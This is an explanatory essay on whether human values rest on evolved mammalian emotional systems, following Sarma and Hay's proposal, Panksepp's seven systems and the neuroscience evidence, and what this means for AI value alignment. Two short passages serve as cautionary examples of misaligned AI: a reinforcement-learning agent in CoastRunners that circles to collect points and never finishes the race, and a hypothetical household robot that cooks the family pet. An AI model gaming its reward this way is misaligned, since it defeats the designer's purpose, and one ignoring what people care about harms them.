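# Can human values be grounded in evolved neural universals, and what would that imply for the value alignment problem?

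## What it means to ground human values in the mammalian brain

Humans and other mammals share brain regions that drive eating, mating, fighting, fleeing and caring for young. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think that human values arise from these regions, and that a good description of them would help engineers build machines that act well by human standards. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) describe human values as mammalian values, plus human cognition, plus several thousand years of social and cultural change. This idea connects affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotion, to the value alignment problem in AI, which is the problem of deciding which values an AI system should act on and getting it to act on them.

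Whether the idea is correct depends a good deal on what "values" and "grounded" mean, and writers in both fields use the words loosely.

### Four things people call values

The word "value" can refer to a momentary want, a stable preference, a value endorsed on reflection, or what is in fact good. For example, the parent of a newborn wants to go back to sleep at three in the morning, but over months consistently puts the baby's needs ahead of sleep. On reflection, the parent thinks this is the right way to live. Whether it actually is right is a separate question.

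A person can want something without valuing it at all. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. For an instant she wants to do it, but she sees no good in it, not even a small good that others outweigh. For Watson, wanting and valuing differ in where a desire comes from and what role it plays in a person's ends. The object may be the same, as when one person wants to eat from hunger and another wants to eat to stay healthy. Watson concedes, however, that people value some activities, such as sex and eating for pleasure, only because they have the appetites for them. This matters for the mammalian view because it means that an appetite, though not itself a value, can be the reason a person values something.

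The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. Because the ranking belongs to that agent, it differs from the claim that X is better than Y. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses "values" for systematic preferences, meaning criteria that lead a person to make consistent choices.

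A stable ranking still doesn't show why the person holds it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, whose ranking would be the same whether it came from ambition or social pressure. They want AI systems to distinguish changes in values that the person would endorse after deliberation from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want.

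If there are objective facts about value, even careful reflection can get them wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes values in this sense as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and notes that philosophers disagree over whether such facts exist. Gabriel thinks AI developers can proceed without settling that dispute, because in practice a machine would follow somebody's beliefs about value rather than the facts themselves.

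AI research tends not to distinguish between the four. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 that cite them, and hand-annotated the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Most of the 94 never define values and use preferences in their place. The sample stops at 2024 and favours well-cited work, but the survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) also found that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The distinction matters here because the claim that values come from the mammalian brain might be true of what a parent wants at three in the morning and false of what the parent believes after thinking it over.

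### The brain regions in question

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Perception, language and planning depend heavily on it, and it is much enlarged in humans. The argument about mammalian values mostly concerns the subcortical regions, which lie beneath it.

The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, regulates temperature, hunger, thirst and hormone release, and contains cells that trigger mating, attack and parental behaviour. The amygdala, deep in each side of the brain, attaches importance to sights, sounds and smells, especially those that signal danger. Much of an animal's learning about what to fear depends on it. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It regulates breathing, heartbeat, sleep and waking, and contains many of the cells that release dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that adjust activity across the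 whole brain. The periaqueductal gray, which surrounds a fluid-filled channel in the upper brainstem, organises freezing, flight, defensive attack and distress cries, and can dampen pain.

These regions work together. Sarma and Hay follow the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who proposed seven emotional systems common to all mammals. In his account, rage and fear involve different parts of the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray. Sarma and Hay treat the border between subcortical regions and cortex as roughly the border between emotion and cognition. The match is only approximate, since their own list assigns grief partly to the anterior cingulate, which is part of the cortex.

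Two species may have similar brain regions or behavior because both inherited the trait from a common ancestor, which biologists call homology, or because each evolved it separately under similar pressures. A human arm and a bat's wing contain the same bones in the same order because both descend from one ancestral forelimb. Bats and butterflies both have wings, but these evolved separately. To determine whether similar brain regions are homologous, biologists compare where they sit, what they connect to, how they develop in the embryo, which genes are active in them, and how widely they occur across the family tree.

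If a circuit in rats and a circuit in humans are homologous, an experiment on the rat is evidence about the human. If the two evolved separately, similar behaviour is only weak evidence that the mechanisms behind it are similar. Even homologous structures, though, can serve quite different functions in different descendants, as the arm and the wing do.

### A parent's care and three senses of grounding

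The claim that evolved brain mechanisms are among the causes of human values is a claim about grounding of origin. The evidence for it is strong in the case of a parent's care for a child. Much of this evidence concerns the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front end of the hypothalamus. *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, a study of marmoset monkeys, argues that evolution should have conserved the basic neural machinery of parental behaviour, since no mammalian species lacks that behaviour. On its own, this argument infers a shared mechanism from shared behaviour, and it would fail if different species had evolved the behaviour separately. But experiments also link the same area to infant care in rats, hamsters, mice, rabbits and sheep. In mice, researchers have traced the retrieval of stray pups mainly to one chemically distinct group of cells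 in the area and the grooming of pups mainly to another. The review *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* reports that disrupting the area sharply reduces maternal behaviour such as nest building, and that brain imaging has identified a human maternal circuit that includes it. The human evidence is weaker because a scan shows which regions are active during an experience but cannot show what would happen without them.

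In most mammals only the mother cares for the young. Fathers and older siblings help in just a few species, including laboratory mice, marmosets and humans. *Distinct roles of amylin and oxytocin signaling in intrafamilial social behaviors* nonetheless identifies the medial preoptic area as the hub of care by mothers, fathers and other helpers. Since the species with paternal care are scattered across the mammals, it probably arose several times, each time using an older neural circuit.

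Grounding of content is the stronger claim that the evolved mechanisms determine what people value, at least in outline. Parents everywhere respond to a crying infant. But they disagree about whether a loving parent would send an eight-year-old to boarding school or choose a daughter's husband, and nobody has found a neural circuit that determines the answer. Defenders of grounding can reply that the circuit provides the outline, which is that the child matters, while upbringing and culture fill in the rest. The strength of their claim then depends on how much the outline includes.

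The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates two questions that people often treat as one: why humans can make moral judgments, and why they make the particular judgments they do. Natural selection might have produced the capacity while people work out the content by reasoning, as they do in physics. Or the capacity might be a by-product of general intelligence, while evolved emotions still shape the content. The entry uses duties to family as an example. Many people believe they owe more to relatives than to strangers, and an inherited tendency to favour kin may have encouraged "family first" customs, which then shaped the belief. If so, biology influenced the content through culture, and other customs could have shaped it differently.

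Grounding of authority adds to grounding of origin and content the claim that a value's evolved source gives it some justification. Suppose that parents put their own children first because they evolved to do so. The same tendency also leads an official to give a public job to an unqualified son, and few people think its evolved origin makes that act any more justified. *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* sorts rodents' responses to pups into nurturing, avoidance and infanticide, and notes that male mice that have never mated often attack pups. Biologists commonly explain such attacks as adaptive, since a female who loses her litter can breed again sooner. If an evolved origin justified a disposition, it would justify these attacks as well as nursing. Anyone who approves of the care and condemns the killing is relying on some other standard. A parent's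 duty doesn't depend on support from biology either, because it may rest on the child's need for care.

### What an AI system would need

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into a normative half, deciding which values or principles an AI system should follow, and a technical half, building the system so that it reliably acts on them. Gabriel doubts that we can solve the technical half first and add the values later. Some training methods maximise a total, which suits a moral theory such as utilitarianism better than one built on rights that no total may override.

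In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and a reward function scores the results, so the system comes to favour whatever scores well. The score can differ from the designer's purpose. Gabriel cites a system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race. Pleasure and pain are the usual biological comparison, and the same caution applies to them, because the signal that shapes what an animal learns to pursue is distinct from what the animal ends up pursuing.

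Engineers can also run the process backwards. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches someone behave and infers the reward function that would explain it. The trouble is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. A parent who gets up at night may want the baby to be comfortable or may want the noise to stop. To choose between such hypotheses a learner needs a prior, the probabilities it gives them before it sees the evidence. For a candidate reward function R and observed behaviour b, Bayes' rule gives

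P(R | b) ∝ P(b | R) × P(R),

where P(R) is the prior. If two candidates predict the behaviour equally well, the terms P(b | R) are equal, and the learner ends with exactly the relative odds it started with. More nights of the same behaviour change nothing. It would take a case where the two predictions differ, such as a baby who is ill and silent. Sarma and Hay propose to draw the prior from what mammals have in common, so that a machine could learn human values from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes on the way.

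The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual explanation for why a sufficiently intelligent machine would not arrive at human values unaided. It holds that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Sarma and Hay illustrate it with a household robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. The robot bears no ill will, but its designers left out what the pet meant to its owners.

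Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text. This concerns how one kind of system acquires its goals and leaves open whether an equally capable system could have others. Heylighen's deeper argument is that an agent that checked every possible course of action against a single goal would never finish. A chess game with about 30 options at each of 60 turns already allows some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Real intelligence therefore needs values of some sort to pick out what is relevant. This argument counts against a machine that evaluates everything by brute calculation, but it does not establish that the values an intelligent agent needs must resemble human ones.

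There are three competing empirical views of where human values come from and what determines their content. The first is that mammals share an emotional base that already contains the outline of what people care about. The second gives the genome a smaller role, supplying inborn reward signals from which each person learns values over a lifetime. The third is that culture provides most of the content, and the evolved brain makes it possible to acquire a culture at all. Everyone in the debate accepts that brains evolved and that children learn, so the views differ mainly over how much each factor determines. The dispute over whether these values have authority is separate, because even if one of the views is entirely correct, the values it explains might be ones that no machine should serve.

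## The proposal that human values are mammalian values plus cognition and culture

Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017) was a clinical psychology student working in a mental hospital when he decided that psychiatry needed to know how the brain produces emotion, so he moved into brain research. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (Davis and Montag, 2019) describes his dissertation, in which he passed small electric currents into rats' brains. The current made a rat attack another rat in a fury at some sites, and quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would, at others. Rats worked to turn the current off at the first kind of site and on at the second. Panksepp concluded that the two attacks came with different feelings, and he then looked for other pairings of behaviour and feeling. He had identified four by 1982 and seven by 1998.

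Panksepp (2010), in *Affective neuroscience of the emotional BrainMind*, calls such feelings "intrinsic values". Pleasant feelings accompany conditions that help an animal survive, and unpleasant ones accompany conditions that endanger it, so a young animal doesn't have to learn that being alone is bad. If Panksepp is right, evolution gave every mammal a rough list of things that matter, which would ground the content of values as well as their origin.

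Panksepp requires six things of a basic emotional system. It must produce a characteristic pattern of behaviour. A few stimuli must set it off without learning, and the arousal must outlast them. While active, it must change what the animal takes in through its senses, and it must guide learning. Finally, higher brain regions must come to regulate it as the animal matures. Montag and Davis (2020), in *Animal Emotions*, give the example of a hiker who stumbles on a snake. On their account, the sight alone sets off FEAR, and the hiker needs time to calm down after getting away.

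### The seven systems

SEEKING moves an animal to explore and look for whatever it lacks. According to *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* (Montag and Panksepp, 2017), hunger and thirst have their own detectors in the body and brain, but both rely on SEEKING to drive the search. The feeling is eager anticipation, more like looking forward to a meal than eating it. Panksepp attributes human curiosity, including intellectual curiosity, to the same circuit. Animals with damage to this circuit on both sides of the brain lose their appetite for nearly everything. Panksepp links low activity in the circuit to depression and excessive activity to mania.

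An animal may attack when something sets off RAGE, such as being pinned down, being denied an expected reward, or finding a rival on its territory. People feel RAGE as anger, and electrically stimulating the brain regions involved can make patients suddenly furious without provocation. The feeling is mostly unpleasant, though Sarma and Hay note that winning a fight can also bring a sense of triumph.

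Pain and danger set off FEAR. Weak stimulation of the circuit makes animals freeze, and stronger stimulation makes them run. Similarly, outside the laboratory, a distant predator causes mild unease, a near one causes freezing or flight, and an animal with no way out will fight, with RAGE adding to its FEAR. Human patients whose FEAR circuit is stimulated describe an intense anxiety that seems to have no cause.

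Sex hormones activate LUST at puberty, leading to courtship and mating. LUST is felt as desire, which becomes unpleasant if unsatisfied. Its circuits differ between males and females. Because the brain and the body develop their sexual characteristics independently, an animal with a male body can have urges typical of females, and vice versa.

CARE depends on hormones too. Towards the end of pregnancy, progesterone falls while oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin rise, and maternal urges strengthen days before the birth. The mother then feeds and protects her young, and feels tenderness towards them. Panksepp thinks evolution reused some of the chemistry of sex for parenting. The same system may also help keep adult partners together.

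The PANIC/GRIEF system responds to separation. A young mammal that loses its mother cries until she finds it. Its distress is a kind of pain, which Panksepp suspects evolved from physical pain. He first called the system PANIC, then added GRIEF because few people understood what he meant. He had noticed that withdrawal from opioid drugs resembles the distress of a broken relationship, and his research group found that low doses of morphine reduced puppies' separation cries.

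Young mammals also chase, pounce on and wrestle one another, often taking turns being on top. Panksepp attributes this to the PLAY system, which he associates with joy. Rats chirp at about 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, when they play and when researchers tickle them. Through play, young animals learn how to behave with others and where the limits are.

The table lists the main regions and chemicals, mostly taken from Panksepp and from Sarma and Hay. The midbrain regions for CARE and PLAY come from *Recognition of the neurobiological insults imposed by complex trauma*, an article on psychotherapy. Glutamate generally excites nerve cells and GABA generally inhibits them. Corticotropin-releasing factor is a stress hormone.

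| System | Main regions | Main chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Ventral tegmental area in the midbrain, nucleus accumbens, medial frontal cortex | Dopamine |
| RAGE | Medial amygdala, hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray | Substance P and glutamate increase it; the brain's own opioids and GABA reduce it |
| FEAR | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal gray | Corticotropin-releasing factor and neuropeptide Y regulate it; GABA reduces it |
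| LUST | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus | Sex hormones, with oxytocin in females and vasopressin in males |
| CARE | Ventromedial hypothalamus, ventral periaqueductal gray | Oxytocin, prolactin, oestrogen |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Periaqueductal gray, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate | Glutamate and corticotropin-releasing factor increase it; opioids, oxytocin and prolactin reduce it |
| PLAY | Midline thalamus, ventral tegmental area | Not yet settled |

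Some of these entries are rough. For example, Sarma and Hay place CARE in the ventromedial hypothalamus, but experiments on parental behaviour point mainly to the medial preoptic area. They also say that researchers have located PLAY less precisely than the other systems.

The list also leaves out some things that mammals care about. Panksepp always wrote of "at least" seven systems. He excluded social dominance because he thought the evidence insufficient and suspected that animals acquire it. He discussed hunger at length but classed it separately from the emotions, which he considered more relevant to personality and mental illness. Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to the theory, say that nobody yet knows how many distinct feelings there are at this level. So Panksepp drew up the list largely with psychiatry in mind, and it is incomplete as a list of basic values because it omits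 food, warmth and freedom from pain.

### Instinct, learning and thought

Panksepp places the seven systems at what he calls the primary level, the lowest of three. This level also includes hunger, thirst and other feelings that track the state of the body, as well as the pleasures and displeasures of the senses.

Learning makes up the secondary level. It can change what triggers an instinct and how a person responds, while the instinct keeps its force. A walker who disturbs a hornets' nest runs from the stings without thinking, and from then on watches out for nests. Davis and Montag point out that people under threat once learned to reach for a sword and now may reach for a pistol.

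The tertiary level is thought, which includes planning, brooding and deliberately controlling one's feelings. It depends mostly on the frontal cortex, and Panksepp believed that researchers could study it properly only in humans. *Animal Emotions* describes someone who hears that a colleague has won a promotion they both wanted. The anger is evolutionarily old and automatic, but feeling envy, judging the decision unfair and hiding the reaction all require thought.

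In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) describes the levels as nested, so that the higher ones incorporate the lower ones and can do only what those allow. Early in life, influence runs mainly from the lower levels to the higher ones. Panksepp thought the newest part of the cortex was nearly a blank slate at birth and that the older systems helped to organise it. In one of his group's experiments, rats with early damage to the frontal cortex played and moved about more than normal rats, and an extra hour of play a day for a week reduced both. His group suggested that play helps the frontal cortex to mature, which then restrains play. In adults, influence runs in both directions. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026), a recent defence of Panksepp's work, argues that the cortex restrains emotion rather than generating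 it.

Panksepp briefly applied the model to morality. He thought LUST could become love, CARE and PLAY could strengthen friendships, and PANIC/GRIEF could underlie customs of mourning together. Empathy and a sense of justice develop later, through social experience. In a short essay, *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, he accepted that theories in which people construct their emotions work best for the higher levels, and argued that evolution best explains the lowest.

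This is a large concession, because most of what people call their values involves the tertiary level. Panksepp admitted that what this level adds to feeling is "currently unknown". If it only mixes the basic emotions with thoughts and memories in endless combinations, the seven systems would contain the raw material of every human value. But if thought and culture can give people something new to care about, the mammalian part of human values is smaller. The case for grounding the content of human values in these systems depends heavily on which of these is true, and Panksepp's three levels are compatible with both.

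### From mammals to machines

Gopal Sarma, of Emory University's medical school, and Nick Hay, of the AI company Vicarious, posted their proposal online in 2016 and published it in *Informatica* in 2017. They propose that Panksepp's systems supply the mammalian values, that human cognition then works on these, and that several thousand years of history produce the particular norms people live by. In their example, a child learns a culture's rules about cooking and eating without living through the events that produced them, and Sarma and Hay think an AI system might do the same.

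They say that mammalian values and human values differ. They think much of what people call values develops from mammalian values through thought and history, and that engineers would not need to build it in from the start. A machine's initial goals might therefore be much simpler than human society would suggest. They also think that many apparent conflicts of value are disputes over how to satisfy shared underlying desires.

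Sarma and Hay next propose replacing the human cognition with artificial cognition. Panksepp had argued that mammals differ more in their cortex than in the regions below it. Sarma and Hay reason that if many kinds of cortex have evolved on one emotional base, engineers might build another kind that evolution would never have produced. One weakness of the analogy is that every natural cortex evolved together with that base and, on Panksepp's account, develops under its influence. Engineers would have to design the connection between an artificial cortex and the emotional base, and Sarma and Hay do not describe how it would work.

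Sarma and Hay distinguish this project, a form of anthropomorphic design, from anthropomorphic bias. Anthropomorphic design is the deliberate choice to build a particular system that resembles the human mind in important ways. Anthropomorphic bias is the habit of assuming that any intelligent machine will behave like a person, and they say it usually takes the form of expecting malice, as in films where robots set out to enslave humanity. Someone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis should reject the bias but can still favour the design. Sarma and Hay add that goals and abilities are not entirely independent in practice. For example, a system for finding a family's best photographs needs computer vision but not computer algebra.

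The household robot that cooks the family pet illustrates the need for such design. Sarma and Hay expect that its owners would get some warning, since a robot with badly specified goals would probably behave oddly in other tasks first. They also point out that the rule the robot breaks would be hard to write down. People love some animals and eat others, and on a farm one animal may be both companion and food. A robot that understood CARE and PANIC/GRIEF would at least expect a family to grieve for its dog. It would still have to learn which animals this family loved, because the seven systems contain no information about that.

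In their most ambitious thought experiment, Sarma and Hay imagine an AI system that starts with a core of mammalian goals and then analyses all of human literature and cinema, along with online news from around the world. It forms and refines hypotheses about what people value, and its goals gradually come to reflect the finer details of human society. Developers have since trained language models on a large part of the written record, but without a mammalian core, so this work does not show what the core would add.

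The thought experiment also leaves open which human values the machine would end up with. Sarma and Hay say that values produced by accidents of history might or might not arise in it. Norms that make sense in a war zone may serve no purpose in peacetime, and a machine that had solved the world's food and energy problems might have no further use for some long-standing human values. But people often want to keep a value after its original purpose is gone, and whether a machine should drop such a value is a moral question. Sarma and Hay see no conflict between their approach and moral philosophy, and they expect researchers to eventually combine the two.

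"Mammalian Value Systems" suggests testing the proposal by applying inverse reinforcement learning to videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals. Researchers could also compare mammals with other animals, or one human culture with another. A close match between humans and other mammals would support the proposal only modestly, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour.

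Sarma and Hay acknowledge that neuroscientists disagree about how mammalian brains compare and what their parts do, but they leave these disputes for later papers. Their argument therefore describes what might follow for AI if Panksepp is broadly right.

### The follow-up papers

The psychologist Adam Safron joined Sarma and Hay for the next two papers. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), the three describe the original decomposition as "simply one possible framing of the problem". They worried that the research behind it might be unreliable, because large replication projects had found that many published results, including results in psychology, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the work. They wanted the neuropsychology of values checked before engineers designed AI systems around it.

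They proposed starting with what they called linchpin results, the findings on which a whole body of research depends. Researchers would nominate studies on an open website and debate which to repeat, perhaps using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. Their first candidates were the findings behind theories of emotion. They acknowledged that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others think people construct emotions largely through social inference, and that Barrett doubts the methods and interpretations behind much of the work on innate emotion.

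They recognised that replication can settle only part of that dispute. If a second laboratory stimulates the same spot in a rat's brain and gets the same attack, that confirms that the current causes the attack. But Barrett's objection is also about what such a result means for human anger, which repeating the experiment would not settle. For disagreements of this kind, they recommended workshops, special journal issues and discussion among experts.

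Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, report that they had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a research-sharing website, to collect suggestions for studies worth repeating. They also divide human values differently. The first part is still the reward systems that all mammals share, to which they tentatively add curiosity and learning skills. The second part is now reward systems with elaborations found only in humans, such as family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. The third part contains what people have produced by deliberating about their values over several thousand years, probably passed on through culture.

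The middle part of the 2016 version was cognition, an ability that a machine could have in another form. The 2018 version replaces it with a set of motives, which a machine with mammalian drives and excellent reasoning might lack. If people have a special motive to belong to groups or to give gifts, then mammalian values plus cognition and culture do not fully account for human values. Sarma and colleagues present the two versions as alternatives without choosing between them. They also call the new one "non-exclusive", which suggests that other ways of dividing up human values could be equally useful.

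### Loyalty to a friend

Suppose a woman's oldest friend is accused of stealing from the company where they both work. Their colleagues avoid him, but she keeps having lunch with him every day and is denied a promotion because of it.

On the mammalian side, her friendship may have begun in something like PLAY and deepened through CARE, and PANIC/GRIEF would make losing him painful. Montag and Panksepp add that bonds and alliances help people survive, so an animal that felt nothing when it lost a companion would be at a disadvantage. Cognition lets her remember what he did for her ten years ago and imagine how he feels when he eats alone. Culture supplies ideas about what friends owe each other, and perhaps stories about people who stood by a friend in disgrace.

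This explanation is plausible, but the opposite choice would have been just as easy to explain. If she had dropped her friend, we could have cited FEAR of losing her job, SEEKING directed at the promotion, and PANIC/GRIEF at the thought of being shut out by her colleagues. The decomposition supplies motives for either decision but no rule for how strong each one should be. A defender might reply that it was only meant to give a machine a reasonable set of motives to consider, which the machine would then weigh by watching what people do. That is fair, but the machine would then rely mostly on observation to discover that she values loyalty.

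Loyalty also differs from affection. The systems explain why she likes her friend's company and would miss him. But people sometimes stand by a friend they no longer much like, because they made a promise or think abandoning him would be wrong. If Panksepp's tertiary level only mixes the basic emotions, some blend of them, perhaps guilt or a fear of shame, must keep her loyal in such a case. If it can add something new, her loyalty may rest partly on a principle that no other mammal has. The model provides no way to tell which explanation is correct.

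The case gets harder if the friend is guilty and asks her to lie to the police. One person would refuse, and another would think that a real friend would lie. Both have the same seven systems, but they differ in upbringing, beliefs and reasoning. A machine that had read the whole human record would have found people who admired each choice. It would know from its mammalian core that friendship matters to people, but it could also have learned that from the reading.

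People can even feel loyalty to something that is not a friend. *Animal Emotions* describes football supporters who fly into a rage when their team loses, although the result changes nothing in their own lives. The book treats this as a learned idea setting off an old emotion. That seems right, but if instinct supplies the emotion's force and learning determines its object, the example is also consistent with the view that evolution provides only reward signals, from which people learn their values.

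Loyalty is no easier to place in the 2018 decomposition. It could belong with the shared mammalian systems because of PLAY and PANIC/GRIEF, with the human elaborations because it resembles group affiliation, or with the products of deliberation because people have argued for centuries about its limits. An engineer would need to know which. If loyalty belongs in the first part, a machine with a mammalian core would already have at least the beginnings of it. If in the second, the engineer would have to add a motive that rats and dogs do not have. If in the third, the machine would have to learn it from people, who disagree about what it requires.

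## Whether mammals share the same emotional systems

Sarma and Hay's proposal assumes that Panksepp was broadly right about the brain. He makes three claims, some with much better support than others. The first is that the same brain regions, connected in much the same way, produce attack, flight, play and parental care in all mammals. The second is that when one of these circuits is active in a rat, the rat feels something like what a person would feel. The third is that there are about seven distinct emotional systems, each with its own wiring.

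Grounding the content of values in shared emotional systems requires mammals to have similar circuits, but perhaps not similar feelings. A circuit that makes mammals protect their young could shape what parents value even if rats feel nothing. The list of shared systems matters more, at least to an engineer, because anyone who wants to give a machine a core of mammalian goals has to decide which goals to include.

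### Stimulating and removing parts of the brain

The physiologist Walter Hess found that an electric current in a cat's hypothalamus could set off what looked like a furious attack. According to Panksepp, Hess privately believed the cats were angry, but he called the behaviour "sham rage" because he feared that behaviourists, who refused to discuss what animals feel, would otherwise ignore the work.

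Later experiments distinguished two kinds of attack. *The Role of the Lateral Hypothalamus in Violent Intraspecific Aggression* describes a consensus that, in cats and rats, the lower middle part of the hypothalamus controls attacks on members of the same species, while the part to the side controls attacks on prey. Researchers have found a similar division in every species studied, including humans. This division fits Panksepp's first experiments, in which rats worked to stop the current that triggered an angry attack but worked to receive the current that triggered a quiet bite. Davis and Montag add that researchers later traced the quiet bite to the SEEKING system.

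Davis and Montag also describe experiments on cats by Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger, who could provoke rage by stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray, the lowest of the three regions. Damage to either the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray abolished rage from the amygdala. Rage from the hypothalamus depended on the periaqueductal gray but not the amygdala, and rage from the periaqueductal gray depended on neither of the other regions. Cats with small injuries in the periaqueductal gray no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

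Brain stimulation that makes an animal attack seems to put it into a state in which it will attack a suitable target, although researchers still disagree about how to interpret the effect. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* gives good reasons to doubt that the stimulation simply drives the muscles used for biting. When researchers used light to switch on the relevant cells in a mouse that was alone in its cage, the mouse moved about slightly more but made none of the movements of an attack. With an opponent present, it attacked, but it often gave up if the opponent had its back to a wall. Rats under electrical stimulation released stress hormones even with no opponent present.

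Researchers can also test whether a brain region matters by removing it. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues, in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and later tested them in pairs. The rats pinned each other about half as often as normal rats, and for less time. But their play looked essentially normal, and an electronic platform that measured its vigour registered no difference. Davis and Montag say further tests suggested that the rats pinned each other less because they moved more clumsily and had a weaker sense of touch. Panksepp's group also asked 16 graduate students to watch two young rats for half an hour and identify which one lacked a cortex, and most chose the wrong rat.

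Much smaller injuries deeper in the brain can do more harm to play. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp studied 54 young rats and found that damage to one small area of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, reduced pinning by 73%. Damage to another area of the thalamus reduced it by 33%. Rats with the more harmful injury also invited play less often, which suggests that they had less desire to play.

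Rats that lose their cortex at birth also suckle, groom, fight and defend themselves, and in one experiment that Davis and Montag cite, six of eight such females raised their litters successfully. However, very young brains can reorganise themselves, so deeper regions could have taken over some of the cortex's normal work. Davis and Montag themselves point out that in people blind from an early age, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision takes on touch and hearing. According to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, rats without a cortex still have the full set of play movements, but a rat needs its cortex, particularly the front part, to adjust those movements to who its partner is and what the partner does.

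In monkeys the cortex seems to matter more. Mota-Rojas, Whittaker and colleagues (2026) report in *Emotional pain in non-human mammals* that electrically stimulating deep brain regions produced full distress calls even in animals without a neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex. But when researchers removed areas of cortex from squirrel monkeys, their isolation calls fell from more than ten a minute to none. Infant macaques with damage to the anterior cingulate made fewer than ten distress calls a minute when separated, compared with more than twenty in intact infants. Mota-Rojas and colleagues think the cortex regulates a feeling that deeper regions generate. That may be right, but the squirrel monkeys' complete loss of isolation calls is more than a loss of fine control.

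### The "triune" brain

Panksepp matched his three levels to layers that evolution added to the brain one after another. His idea resembles the "triune brain" of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who thought that evolution added an emotional brain to a reptilian one, and then a reasoning brain.

Biologists now generally reject this history. Mammals did not descend from modern reptiles, and all vertebrates have a forebrain, which has kept evolving in each lineage, as have the structures beneath it. Kret, Massen and de Waal (2022) point out in *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* that humans share most of even their supposedly recent brain architecture with other mammals and with birds. They also think it too simple to assign feelings to the cortex, because brain imaging links human feelings of social exclusion and depression to much older structures.

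Panksepp could accept much of this criticism. He called the layering relative, and thought that the levels of an intact brain were thoroughly interwoven. The case for shared circuits also doesn't depend on MacLean's account of how the brain evolved. The experiments on cats show that rage from the hypothalamus needs the periaqueductal gray, and this would be true whichever region evolved first. But the criticism does undermine the inference that a region must produce the most basic emotions because it is old. It also makes the cortex look less like a separate part that engineers could replace with an artificial one, as Sarma and Hay propose.

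The evidence for shared circuits is therefore good for attack, defence and parental care. It is weaker for play and separation distress, where much of it comes from a few species and the role of the cortex seems to vary. For most of these behaviours, researchers cannot run the decisive experiments on people.

### A puff of air in humans and mice

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, tested both people and mice with a brief puff of air to the eye, like the one opticians use to test for glaucoma. The puff is safe and mildly unpleasant, and researchers can repeat it many times with exact timing. People received 40 puffs in blocks of eight, and mice received runs of eight puffs three seconds apart.

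Humans and mice both blinked at once, then kept the eye partly closed for a while after the puff ended. Kauvar and colleagues suspected that the blink was a reflex and the later closure an expression of emotion. To test this, they used ketamine, an anaesthetic that blunts emotion at doses too low to make people unconscious.

Four healthy volunteers received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another, in random order. On salt water they called the puffs "unpleasant", and one said "it made me jump!" On ketamine they still noticed the puffs and blinked, but the later eye closure shrank and they largely stopped minding. The volunteers whose eye closure changed most also reported the greatest change in how the puffs felt. All of them had taken ketamine before and could probably tell which visit was which, so their descriptions are weaker evidence than the changes in their eye closure.

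In five mice, ketamine and the related drug PCP had the same effect on the eyelids. Diazepam, a sedative, and buprenorphine, an opioid, did not separate the two phases in this way, and full anaesthesia eliminated both. Over a run of puffs, the mice closed their eyes further and further and took some time to reopen them. In a separate test, six mice became less interested in a sweet drink after a run of puffs. Such a lasting change in an unrelated behaviour looks more like a mood than a reflex.

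Kauvar and colleagues recorded brain activity in patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recruited 27 patients and gave 16 of them the puffs. They excluded two who had received ketamine as a rapid injection, then analysed the seven of the remaining 14 whose later eye closure changed under ketamine and then recovered, which gave them 458 recording channels. In mice, they recorded thousands of single nerve cells in 13 sessions with 10 animals.

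In both species, the puff triggered a fast response that spread through much of the brain almost immediately. A slower response followed, which also spread widely and lasted well beyond the puff. Ketamine did not change the fast response but shortened the slow one. It also made brain activity fade faster when there were no puffs, and weakened the coordination between the sites where activity normally persisted.

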